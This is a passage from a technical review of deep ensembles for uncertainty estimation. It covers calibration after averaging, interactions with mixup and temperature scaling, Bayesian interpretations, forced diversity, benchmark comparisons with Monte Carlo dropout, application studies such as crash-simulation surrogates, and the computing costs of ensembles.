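Averaging improved calibration for the uncorrected networks, which were overconfident, but raised the ECE of the calibrated ones from 2.1% to 13.2%. Much of that increase arose because the ensemble was 7.6 points more accurate than its members and its confidence did not rise to match. The ensemble still had a better NLL and Brier score than the calibrated members, as follows from the inequalities. Most early studies of deep ensembles tested overconfident networks, and Rahaman and Thiery believe this is why ensembles gained a reputation for improving calibration in general.

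Choosing the temperature to calibrate the average mattered more than whether it was applied before or after averaging. Rahaman and Thiery also tried scaling the members before averaging, using one shared temperature chosen to calibrate the average. This worked about as well as correcting the average afterwards, and it left the individual members slightly overconfident. The best members for an ensemble can therefore be miscalibrated individually.

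Wu and Gales (2021) proved in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an ensemble must be underconfident if it is more accurate than its calibrated members. A member is calibrated in this sense if its average confidence over a test set equals its accuracy. The ensemble's average confidence can't exceed the members' average confidence, which equals their average accuracy. If the ensemble is more accurate than that, its confidence is too low. A weaker kind of calibration survives averaging. If each member's average predicted probability for every class equals that class's frequency, so does the ensemble's, because averaging equal numbers doesn't change them.

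In their experiments on CIFAR-100, Wu and Gales found smaller effects than Rahaman and Thiery had. The ECE of an ensemble of Wide ResNets, a family of image classifiers, was 3.2% without correction, 1.9% with a separate temperature for each member and 1.8% with one temperature applied after averaging. It fell to 1.2% with six temperatures, one for each range of ensemble confidence. For an ensemble of DenseNet-121 networks, which have a different design, the ECE was 1.6% without correction, and no correction changed it much. With the smaller DenseNet-100, correction reduced the ECE but raised the NLL from 0.670 to as much as 0.691. This can happen because Wu and Gales chose the temperatures to minimize ECE, whereas Rahaman and Thiery minimized NLL.

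Correcting an ensemble takes little extra data. Another of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments used only 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 950 for training and 50 for choosing the temperature. Without correction, the ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen, even as the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432. Correcting the average of fifteen networks reduced the ECE to 3.2% and the Brier score to 0.406. On photographs with added noise, a similar correction reduced an ensemble's ECE from 15.1% to 1.7%. That is a good result for a method that often fails under distribution shift, but it covers only one type of noise.

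### Training methods that already lower confidence

The single networks in the 1,000-photograph experiment were not overconfident, because Rahaman and Thiery had trained them with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". Mixup usually improves accuracy, and it also lowers confidence because the training labels are rarely 100% for one class.

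Mixup and ensembling each improve the calibration of an overconfident network by lowering its confidence. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* that together they lower it too much. For deep ensembles of four Wide ResNets, mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.7% to 97.1% but also raised ECE from 0.8% to 6.2%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.9% and ECE from 2.1% to 9.4%. Label smoothing, which moves part of each label's probability to the other classes, caused the same problem when applied strongly. The problem also occurred with Monte Carlo dropout, so the cause is averaging in general, not anything specific to deep ensembles.

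The lower confidence helped on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted photographs, where networks tend to be overconfident. On these images, mixup reduced the deep ensemble's ECE from 9.8% to 8.0% for CIFAR-10 and from 13.8% to 8.9% for CIFAR-100. An engineer who expects many corrupted inputs might reasonably accept worse calibration on ordinary ones.

Wen and colleagues proposed using mixup only for classes on which the network is currently overconfident, such as cats and dogs, and not for easy ones like ships. This only partly fixed the problem for deep ensembles, whose ECE was 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 5.2% on CIFAR-100. AugMix, which distorts images without changing their labels, worked better on CIFAR-10, reducing the ECE to 0.6%. They argue that AugMix avoids the problem because the labels stay certain. But on CIFAR-100 the ensemble's ECE with AugMix was 5.1%, more than twice that of the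 plain ensemble, so keeping labels unchanged does not always prevent the harm to calibration.

### Where the disagreement comes from

All these effects depend on the members making different predictions, even though they share a design and a training set. The usual explanation for their differences uses the loss landscape, a map on which each point is a possible setting of the network's weights and the height of the ground is the training loss. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill until it reaches low ground. A large network has many low regions, and different starting points lead to different ones.

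Networks with different weights can make the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared networks by their predictions as well as their weights. They trained three network designs on CIFAR-10, with accuracies between 64% and 90%, and ran further tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

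Fort and colleagues saved copies of each network during training and found that copies from later in the same run made similar predictions. Networks trained from different random starts disagreed on many more photographs. The researchers also generated new networks around a single trained solution by applying dropout, moving the weights in random directions, and drawing weights from two kinds of Gaussian distribution fitted to the last steps of training. Some of these new networks had weights far from the original's, but their predictions stayed close to its predictions. When the changes were large enough to alter the predictions substantially, accuracy fell. Separately trained networks had a better combination of accuracy and disagreement, and their advantage grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks.

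Separately trained networks disagreed more on out-of-distribution inputs than networks sampled around a single solution. Fort and colleagues showed house-number photographs to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured disagreement among five networks by their KL divergence from the average prediction. The divergence was 0.384 for separate training runs, 0.153 for copies from one run, 0.155 for random directions, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two Gaussian methods. Averaging can't correct an overconfident prediction that all the networks share, which may be why methods that explore only one solution do worse under distribution shift.

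Training has two sources of randomness, the starting weights and the order of the data, and Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights matter more. When both were fixed, training runs on Google's TPU chips produced identical networks, but runs on GPUs produced slightly different ones.

Training networks from different random starting weights does not make their errors independent. Two networks with 90% accuracy on a ten-class task would disagree on 18.9% of inputs if their errors were unrelated. Fort and colleagues derived this limit and found that even separately trained networks stay below it. A low-loss path can also connect two solutions, so they need not lie in isolated regions of low loss. Networks along such a path have similar accuracy but make different predictions, which supports focusing on predictions rather than the shape of the loss landscape.

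Later evidence supports this account. Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey found that methods which reach several distinct solutions consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates, although it also found that some single networks are excellent at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

Bayesian averaging gives another explanation for why several distinct solutions help. With training data $\mathcal D$, it predicts

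$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal D)\, dw$$

Here $p(w \mid \mathcal D)$ is the posterior, which gives the probability of each setting of the weights $w$ after seeing the data. Ordinary training in effect replaces the posterior with a single point. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue that a deep ensemble replaces the posterior with several well-chosen points and therefore approximates the integral better.

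"Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization" argues that an ensemble can approximate the Bayesian prediction, which averages over all probable weights, without approximating the whole posterior. If two probable settings of the weights produce the same function, including the second adds little to the average. A few settings from different regions can therefore approximate the prediction better than many from one region. The paper tests this on a small regression problem, using 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method of sampling from the posterior, to calculate the prediction almost exactly. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to this reference, and the match improved as networks were added. A standard Bayesian approximation centred on one region was far too confident in the gaps between the data, and drawing more samples from it did not help.

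Lakshminarayanan and colleagues contrasted their method with Bayesian averaging, which converges on a single model as data accumulate. Wilson and Izmailov reply that deep ensembles do the same. The members all have the same architecture and are fitted to the same data, so with enough data they should converge on the same function, as the posterior would.

A more serious objection is that the approximation is crude. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) states that it assumes an equal mixture of points, each at a local peak of the posterior, can stand in for the full posterior. The mixture ignores the spread around each peak. It also gives a narrow peak the same weight as a broad one, though the broad one may contain far more of the probability.

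Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tested how closely deep ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging on modern networks, using hundreds of TPU chips to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full training data. Deep ensembles performed well, but their predictive distributions differed from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The more exact Bayesian networks detected out-of-distribution inputs well but were surprisingly inaccurate under distribution shift. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had warned that even exact Bayesian averaging might not be robust when the data change. If ensembles do well under shift, it can't be because they closely match the exact posterior.

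If the main weakness of deep ensembles were that each member represents its region of the posterior by a single point, adding samples around each member should help. Wilson and Izmailov added 20 samples per member and improved the negative log-likelihood on badly blurred photographs. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that the advantage of modelling the posterior around each member disappears on data similar to the training data once the ensembles are large enough. Plain deep ensembles then do as well as ensembles of Bayesian networks, or better.

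Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, defend the stronger claim that deep ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging. This requires an unusual prior (the distribution over network weights before the data are taken into account). They show that the ensemble implicitly learns this prior from the training data, and that it consists of isolated points. If only the trained networks have prior probability, and they have equal prior probability and fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule counts them equally, which gives a plain average. But a prior that depends on the data no longer describes what was plausible beforehand, so calling the method Bayesian in this sense gives little independent reason to trust its probabilities.

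The Bayesian interpretation helps explain why distinct solutions are more useful than many similar ones, but calibration still has to be measured. Bayesian neural networks often perform better with a "cold" posterior, one that is more concentrated than Bayes' rule prescribes. Rahaman and Thiery suspect that this is connected to their own results. The temperatures that best corrected their ensembles were always below 1, which means the averaged predictions were underconfident.

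### When forcing members to disagree makes the ensemble worse

If an ensemble improves on its members only where they differ, training them to differ more looks like an obvious next step. Rearranging the NLL inequality gives

$$\text{ensemble NLL} = \text{average member NLL} - \text{diversity}$$

where diversity is the difference between the two sides. More diversity helps only if the members do not get worse by the same amount or more. Random forests benefit from this trade, because their trees are weak and each makes many errors that the others can correct.

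In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether neural network ensembles benefit when their members are encouraged to disagree. They trained 574 ensembles, mostly of four members, and added to the training objective one of four terms that rewarded or penalized disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and had no significant effect on another 29%. For ensembles of three networks on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% with ordinary training to 71.1% with a moderate reward and 70.2% with a strong one. A small penalty left accuracy almost unchanged at 71.4%.

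Large networks are right and confident about most inputs, and a probability can't exceed 100%, so an ensemble's members can become substantially more diverse on those inputs only if at least one becomes less confident. Suppose four members each assign 99% probability to the correct answer. The ensemble's NLL is 0.010 and its diversity is zero. If one member drops to 60%, diversity rises by 0.022, but the average member NLL rises by 0.125, so the ensemble's NLL increases to 0.114.

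Extra disagreement would help if it were limited to the inputs that the ensemble gets wrong, but those inputs can't be identified during training. Abe and colleagues found that their reward produced the most disagreement on test photographs that an ordinary ensemble would mostly have classified correctly. Two other results fit this explanation. Large regression networks can benefit from forced diversity because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Forced diversity also does less harm to classifiers trained with label smoothing, which are less confident.

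Diversity is mildly useful when it doesn't weaken the members. Abe and colleagues built over 1,000 ensembles from networks with similar performance and found that mixing designs gave slightly better results than repeating one design. Using more accurate members helped much more, even though accurate networks tend to make nearly identical predictions. In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, Stickland and Murray (2020) distorted the training images differently for each member and mixed in some undistorted images. This improved both accuracy and calibration, on ordinary and on out-of-distribution data. Unlike a reward for disagreement, this method never pushes a member away from an answer just because the others gave it.

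## How strong is the evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty better?

Deep ensembles have beaten Monte Carlo dropout in most direct comparisons, and their lead is clearest on corrupted photographs. But the evidence is more limited than the method's reputation suggests. Most of it comes from image classifiers that are small by current standards, and part of the early advantage in regression did not come from averaging. Two studies from 2026 also found dropout better calibrated.

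### The 2017 experiments

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues first tested ensembles of five networks on ten standard regression datasets, on subjects ranging from Boston house prices to wine. The networks were tiny, with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units. The researchers compared the ensembles with the published results of Monte Carlo dropout and probabilistic backpropagation, an approximate Bayesian method. They repeated most tests on 20 splits of the data.

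The ensembles had a lower average NLL than dropout on eight of the ten datasets, although on two of the eight the difference was far smaller than the variation between splits. Dropout had the lower typical error on eight datasets, for example 1.66 against 2.09 on data about the energy use of buildings. The researchers attributed this to training their networks to minimise NLL rather than squared error. A test in their appendix supports this explanation. Five networks trained on squared error had a typical error of only 1.61 on the energy data, but their NLL was very poor, at 9.54.

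The comparison with dropout also changed two things at once, because each member learned to predict its own variance as well as being one of five. The appendix includes single networks with a learned variance, so the two effects can be separated. (In regression the NLL can be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1.)

| NLL, lower is better | Monte Carlo dropout | One network with learned variance | Ensemble of five |
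|---|---|---|---|
| Building energy | 1.99 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Robot arm | −0.95 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Ship propulsion | −3.80 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| House prices | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete strength | 3.04 | 3.22 | 3.06 |

On the first three datasets, a single network with a learned variance beat dropout. Averaging five such networks improved results further on two of them and made no difference on the third. On house prices and concrete, the single network did worse than dropout, and the ensemble did about as well as dropout. Averaging usually helped, but the largest gains over dropout came at least as much from the learned variance as from averaging.

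Ensembles estimate uncertainty much less accurately without the learned variance. The researchers trained five networks on squared error to predict the release years of songs, and used only the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. Intervals that should have contained 80% of the true years contained 20%.

For classification, ensembles beat dropout on handwritten digits and on photographs of house numbers, with as many members as dropout had forward passes. On ImageNet the researchers lacked the computing power for a comparison with dropout and tested only the effect of ensemble size:

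| Ensemble size | Top-1 error | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

Top-1 error is the share of photographs for which the label the model rates most probable is wrong. An ensemble of five members achieved 88% of the improvement that an ensemble of ten did on all three measures.

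A short calculation explains why the gains shrink so quickly. For one input with true answer $y$, let $\mu$ be the average prediction of an unlimited number of members, and let $V$ be the variance of one member's prediction around $\mu$. Averaging $M$ independent training runs divides this variance by $M$, so the expected Brier score is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar p - y\|^2 = \|\mu - y\|^2 + \frac{V}{M}$$

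Five members therefore remove 80% of $V$, and ten remove 90%. The ImageNet results fit this pattern closely, with the formula $0.270 + 0.047/M$ matching the measured Brier score to within 0.001 for every ensemble size $M$ from 1 to 10.

According to the same fit, an unlimited number of these networks would lower the Brier score from 0.317 to about 0.270, a reduction of 15%. The other 85% of the score comes from mistakes that the networks share and from photographs with ambiguous labels, and adding networks would not remove it.

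The last experiments in the 2017 paper used out-of-distribution inputs. Networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters. Adding members raised the entropy of the ensemble's predictions on letters much faster than adding passes did for dropout, which remained almost certain about some letters. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Networks trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects gave a similar result. The paper presents these results as histograms, so the direction of the advantage is clear but its size is hard to state.

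### Corrupted photographs, text and advertising

A deployed classifier probably receives bad pictures of familiar objects more often than pictures of entirely new classes. Ovadia and colleagues built their 2019 benchmark around this problem. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each, giving 80 corrupted versions of each test set. They also tested the methods on newsgroup posts, online advertising and bacterial DNA.

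The ensembles had ten members. On the image and advertising data, dropout averaged predictions from 128 forward passes, so it used more computation per prediction than the ensembles. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the ECE across the corrupted versions of each dataset.

| ECE | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 |
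| One network, temperature scaled | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.043 / 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |

On photographs, the ensemble's advantage appears where calibration is hardest. The upper quartile of its calibration error on ImageNet was 0.053, about half of dropout's and a third of a single network's. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly distorted pictures but became less effective as the distortion grew.

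Dropout had the lowest ECE at the lower quartile on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and was marginally ahead at the median on CIFAR-10. But the ensemble had better Brier scores on both. On ImageNet, the median Brier score was 0.667 for the ensemble, 0.733 for an ordinary single network and 0.754 for dropout. Dropout's probabilities were therefore less useful there, even though its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.299 for the ensemble, 0.349 for dropout and 0.425 for the single network.

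The evidence for ensembles is weakest on the advertising task, which was to predict clicks from 37 million examples. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical values at random. The ensemble's ECE was no better than that of a single network. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, 0.366 against dropout's 0.373, but dropout scored better once more than 60% of the values were replaced. Temperature scaling gave worse results than leaving the network's outputs unadjusted.

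Variational inference learns a probability distribution for every weight and draws from it for each prediction. It was the best method by a wide margin on strongly shifted handwritten digits, though the least accurate on ordinary ones. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet, and on the advertising data it had an NLL of 7.48, compared with 0.79 for a single network. Testing a new method on digits takes the least computing, but the ranking of methods there did not hold on the other two datasets.

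On text, ensembles were the only method with consistently higher entropy on posts from newsgroups absent from the training data. They also performed best on bacterial DNA, in a test that mixed ten known classes of bacteria with 60 unknown ones. But even ensembles were right on fewer than 65% of the sequences they classified with at least 90% confidence. A hospital or laboratory that relied on that confidence would be badly misled.

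Results on CIFAR-10 kept improving as the ensemble grew to 50 members, but five members gave most of the gain, which is consistent with the $V/M$ formula. Doubling the width of a single network did not improve results under medium or strong shift.

The benchmark calls for some caution because Lakshminarayanan was one of its authors, so it was not an independent check on the 2017 results. It also applied temperature scaling only to single networks, not to ensembles or dropout, so it does not show how much of each method's lead this simple correction would have removed.

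### From synthetic streets to real ones

Researchers at Uppsala University and ETH Zurich ran an independent test, reported in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2019). They trained networks only on computer-generated street scenes and tested them on photographs of real streets. One task was to label every pixel as road, car, pavement and so on. The other was to estimate the distance to every point in the scene from a camera image and a sparse set of laser measurements.

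The experiments compared ensembles and dropout at equal numbers of forward passes, up to 16, and were repeated to measure how much the results varied. They also tested separately whether uncertainty ranks errors correctly, so that discarding the most uncertain pixels also discards the worst mistakes, and whether it is calibrated, meaning that its size matches the errors that actually occur. A model whose uncertainty estimates are all a tenth of what they should be can rank its errors perfectly and still be badly overconfident.

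Ensembles ranked errors better than dropout on the distance task, but the two methods improved at a similar rate with more passes. They differed more in calibration. On the distance task, the ensemble's calibration improved as members were added, while dropout's steadily worsened with more passes. On the labelling task, the ensemble's expected calibration error dropped sharply and then levelled off as averaging its overconfident members moved it from clear overconfidence to slight underconfidence. Dropout also improved but was still somewhat overconfident.

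This is good evidence for the kind of shift that engineers worry about, because synthetic streets differ from real ones in more than a single type of blur or noise. The main reservation is that Gustafsson and colleagues used a fixed dropout rate of 50% in layers they chose in advance, and they accept that careful tuning might let dropout match ensembles on a particular task. Ensembles have the advantage of not needing this tuning.

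### Comparing methods at their best temperature

One method can have a worse NLL than another only because nobody has corrected its temperature. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues therefore argued in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) that researchers should compare methods only after giving each its best temperature. They split the test set in half, chose the temperature on one half, measured the log-likelihood on the other, and averaged over five random splits.

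The correction changed the rankings so that single networks trained in the ordinary way mostly matched dropout, variational inference and another Bayesian approximation on three of the network designs. Much of the apparent benefit of those methods came from a better temperature setting.

Deep ensembles kept their lead. To express its size, Ashukha and colleagues converted each method's score into the number of independently trained networks that would do equally well. If $\mathrm{CLL}$ is the log-likelihood at the best temperature (higher is better), a method that averages $k$ predictions has a deep ensemble equivalent of

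$$\mathrm{DEE}(k) = \min\bigl\{\, l \ge 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{ensemble}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{method}}(k) \,\bigr\}$$

with interpolation between whole numbers. The 2017 ImageNet results can illustrate the idea, although their NLL is uncorrected. An ensemble of two scored 0.867 and an ensemble of three 0.836, so a method that scored 0.850 would be worth about 2.5 members, no matter how many forward passes it used.

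By this measure, many popular methods that average dozens of predictions did only as well as an ensemble of a handful of separately trained networks. Dropout and the other methods built around one trained solution did worst. Methods that collect several solutions during one long training run did much better, and on the CIFAR datasets the size of the equivalent ensemble grew almost in proportion to the number of predictions. On CIFAR-10, one of these methods matched 100 separately trained networks with about 70 predictions. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the separately trained networks needed longer training in that case, so the measure depends on how well those networks are trained.

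Test-time augmentation, a much simpler technique, runs a network on several randomly cropped and mirrored versions of the same image and averages the predictions. It also did surprisingly well on ImageNet, where one network with augmentation came close to a plain deep ensemble with the same number of forward passes. Combining the two was better still, but only after temperature scaling. Without temperature scaling, augmentation improved the ensemble's accuracy but worsened its log-likelihood.

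Ashukha and colleagues also object to a common test of uncertainty, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Models make different mistakes, so each has a different set of right and wrong answers to separate. An accurate model whose few errors are hard to spot may score worse than a poor model whose errors are easy to spot. The objection doesn't apply to out-of-distribution detection, where the researcher decides in advance which inputs count as unfamiliar.

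These results are for test images like the training images, so they complement the benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues. Across the models in the study, the corrected log-likelihood had a correlation of more than 0.95 with accuracy, so much of the apparent improvement in uncertainty estimates on such images may come from better classification. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* reports that disagreement between members adds little to an ensemble's ability to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

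### Tests in science and engineering

Recent studies have compared ensembles with other methods on practical applications instead of standard image datasets. The results are more mixed, and each study covers only one application.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, trained networks to filter telescope detections. Subtracting an old image of the sky from a new one reveals exploding stars, but it also produces a great many false detections. The researchers tested their networks on 4,820 detections that people had checked by hand:

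| | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.453 | 0.074 | 0.063 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.334 | 0.069 | 0.041 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.314 | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Two linked networks with dropout | 0.292 | 0.063 | 0.038 |

The ensemble scored better than dropout on both proper scoring rules but worse on expected calibration error (ECE). Its uncertainty also tracked image difficulty more closely, rising for faint detections and for supernovae far from their peak brightness. ECE alone would be a poor reason to prefer dropout, because temperature scaling might well remove the difference.

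The last row is harder to dismiss, since that method beat the ensemble on every score with only two trained networks. But those networks were trained differently. The labels were deliberately rough. Simulated supernovae counted as real, and every detection from the actual survey counted as false, although a few were genuine. The two linked networks helped each other leave out examples that looked mislabelled, whereas the ensemble's members learned from every example. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues say they don't yet know whether the gain came from this training or from combining two networks with dropout. If it came from the training, an ensemble of networks trained the same way might outperform the two linked networks.

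In *Active learning for photonic crystals*, Lopez, Loh and colleagues (2026) compared a ten-member ensemble with a single network whose last layer was Bayesian. The network predicted an optical property of patterned materials, and its uncertainty determined which materials to simulate next. With a Bayesian last layer, the variance of the prediction can be calculated from a formula, so it needs one forward pass and no repeated sampling.

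The single network and the ensemble ranked their errors about equally well and led to similar accuracy at every stage. On average, the single network needed 935 simulated examples to reach the accuracy that random selection reached with 2,500. The ensemble did about as well but used roughly ten times the computation.

This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who found that Bayesian last layers did worse than an ordinary network on shifted photographs and text. Two differences between the settings probably explain the disagreement. The materials all came from one collection, so there was no distribution shift, and choosing the next simulation requires only a correct ranking. Lopez and colleagues say that their purpose does not require calibrated values. An engineer with the same purpose has little reason to use an ensemble, but one who must state an error margin can't conclude much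 from this study.

### When all the members are wrong together

The worst result for ensembles comes from car design. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained networks to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms when it hits a barrier. A full simulation takes about 15 minutes, while a network can make a prediction almost instantly. Chavare ran 90 simulations with different steel thicknesses, using 85 for training and five for testing. For the test, Chavare tracked one point on the front of the beam at 101 moments during the crash.

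Each method produced a band of two standard deviations on either side of its average prediction. Such a band should contain the true position about 95% of the time.

| | Average error | Truth inside the band | Average width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 passes | 4.50% | 100% | 13.8 mm |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.89% | 42% | 7.7 mm |

The ensemble was more accurate but far too confident. In one test crash, its uncertainty band was 2.4 mm wide, and the true value lay outside it 95% of the time. Nine of the ten members had learned nearly the same function and made nearly the same error.

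Three of the test crashes had bands 10 to 11 mm wide, which contained the true value about two-thirds of the time. These better results were largely an accident of training, because the tenth member had trained badly and its predictions widened the bands. If nine members agree and one differs from them by a distance $d$, the standard deviation is $0.3d$ and the band is $1.2d$ wide, so one member that is 9 mm off is enough to produce a band of about 11 mm.

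In the earlier formula, the spread of the members measures $V$, and the error of their average is $\mu - y$. The two need not be similar in size, but they tend to rise together when unfamiliar inputs allow the networks' predictions to differ. Here only two thicknesses varied, and Chavare suggests that almost every training run reached an equivalent solution because the problem was so simple.

How much this counts against deep ensembles in general is debatable. The test used five crashes and one measured point, and the 101 moments of a crash are far from independent. Dropout's perfect score also means that its bands were, if anything, too wide. More importantly, the ensemble members did not predict their own variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had warned against this shortcut in 2017, when 80% intervals built this way contained only 20% of the answers.

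The full method might have avoided much of the failure. The nine good members had errors of about 2.2% to 2.3% on the training crashes and 2.5% on the test crashes. Since the error was already present in the training data, a network trained to predict its size could probably have learned it. This works only for errors that appear in the training data. If the members fit that data closely but all make the same errors on new inputs, neither their disagreement nor their learned variances will reveal the problem.

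Either way, Chavare's advice to measure how often the bands contain the true value on held-out cases still applies, whatever the method's reputation. The telescope study's labels pose a similar risk, because fifty networks trained on the same wrong labels can all become confident in the same wrong answer.

### Do the results carry over to large pretrained models?

The strongest evidence for deep ensembles comes from networks that started from random weights. Many engineers now fine-tune a large model instead, which means taking one already trained on a huge collection of images or text and training it briefly on their own task. They usually make an ensemble by fine-tuning the same model several times, so the members share most of their training and start fine-tuning from the same weights.

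The comparisons above barely cover this situation. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* states that no large survey had tested recent Bayesian methods on realistic tasks, and it extends the testing to large transformers and to distribution shifts in real data. Three small studies from 2026 do not fill the gap either, because they trained their networks from scratch on specialised data.

The guarantee that an ensemble's NLL and Brier score are no worse than its members' average also holds for large pretrained models. The size of the improvement depends on $V$, which is probably smaller when members share pretraining. Fort and colleagues found that networks differ more because of their starting weights than because of the order of the data. Fine-tuned members have the same starting weights, except in any newly added layers. If sharing these weights halved the variance, the improvement in Brier score from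 five members on ImageNet would fall from about 0.037 to 0.019.

Ensemble members that share pretraining also share mistakes. If the original collection contained few pictures of a rare skin disease, or mislabelled them, every member has the same weakness, and their agreement on such a picture is weak evidence that they are right. The crash study shows how serious shared mistakes can be even without pretraining.

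Calibration is another reason for doubt. Several newer image models are not overconfident, and averaging their predictions would make them underconfident, or more underconfident if they already were. Fitting a temperature to the ensemble can correct this on data similar to the training data, but the remaining benefit is then mostly better accuracy.

The figures for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet are therefore not a reliable forecast for a fine-tuned model. Engineers can make a better forecast with little computation by fine-tuning two copies and running both on inputs from the intended setting. The expected squared distance between two members' predictions is $2V$, so half the average squared distance estimates $V$. An ensemble of $M$ should then improve the Brier score by about $V(1 - 1/M)$ over a single member. This estimate needs no labels, but finding the errors that both copies share requires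 labelled examples, which should also come from the intended setting.

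## What does an ensemble cost in training, memory, hardware and response time?

An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ training runs, $M$ stored sets of weights and $M$ forward passes per input, plus the energy for these. Latency, the time between an input and the response, can grow less than $M$-fold because several members can run at once.

| | One network | Ensemble of $M$ | Monte Carlo dropout, $S$ passes |
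|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1 | $M$ | 1 |
| Stored sets of weights | 1 | $M$ | 1 |
| Forward passes per input | 1 | $M$ | $S$ |
| Latency, passes in turn | $t$ | $Mt$ | $St$ |
| Latency, one processor per pass | $t$ | time of the slowest member | about $t$ |

Dropout takes less computation to train and less memory to store than an ensemble, but it often takes more computation to run. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, compared the two on predicting the airflow around cars. Their ensemble took five training runs and five passes per car, while dropout took one training run and 20 passes. In one comparison in *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a single network took 5.8 billion operations, a deep ensemble 23.2 billion and dropout 58.1 billion. Some studies use far more passes, such as *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), which used 200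 per prediction, although 50 gave much the same results.

Disagreement measured from only a few passes is also unreliable. Tangsali and colleagues give the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from $S$ independent Gaussian samples as roughly $1/\sqrt{2(S-1)}$. That is 35% for five members and 16% for 20 passes. An engineer can add dropout passes after training, but each extra ensemble member requires another training run.

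Training is usually the easiest of these demands to meet, since the members can train in parallel. Engineers also tend to train many networks while searching for good settings, and they don't have to repeat that search for each member. The extra training is a greater burden for a system that needs retraining every week.

### Running the members in turn or in parallel

Suppose a camera delivers a frame every 40 ms and one network takes 12 ms to process it. If the networks run one after another on a single processor, an ensemble of three takes 36 ms per frame and keeps up with the camera, but an ensemble of five takes 60 ms and falls 20 ms further behind with every frame. By the time it has processed the first ten seconds of video, it is five seconds late. To keep up, it would have to skip one frame in three.

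Five processors, one per member, would bring the latency back to 12 ms, but this camera doesn't need an answer that quickly. With $P$ processors and members that each take time $t$, the latency is

$$\left\lceil \frac{M}{P} \right\rceil t$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two processors are enough here. One runs three members and the other runs two, and the answer is ready after 36 ms.

An ensemble lowers throughput, the number of inputs a system processes per unit of time, even when running its members in parallel keeps latency the same. One processor running one network can handle 83 frames a second. Five processors running a five-member ensemble in parallel also handle 83, because every processor has to work on every frame. If each processor instead ran a copy of the single network on different frames, the five could handle 417. A car with one camera may never need that capacity,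 but a company that answers millions of requests a day would have to buy five times as many processors to run the ensemble.

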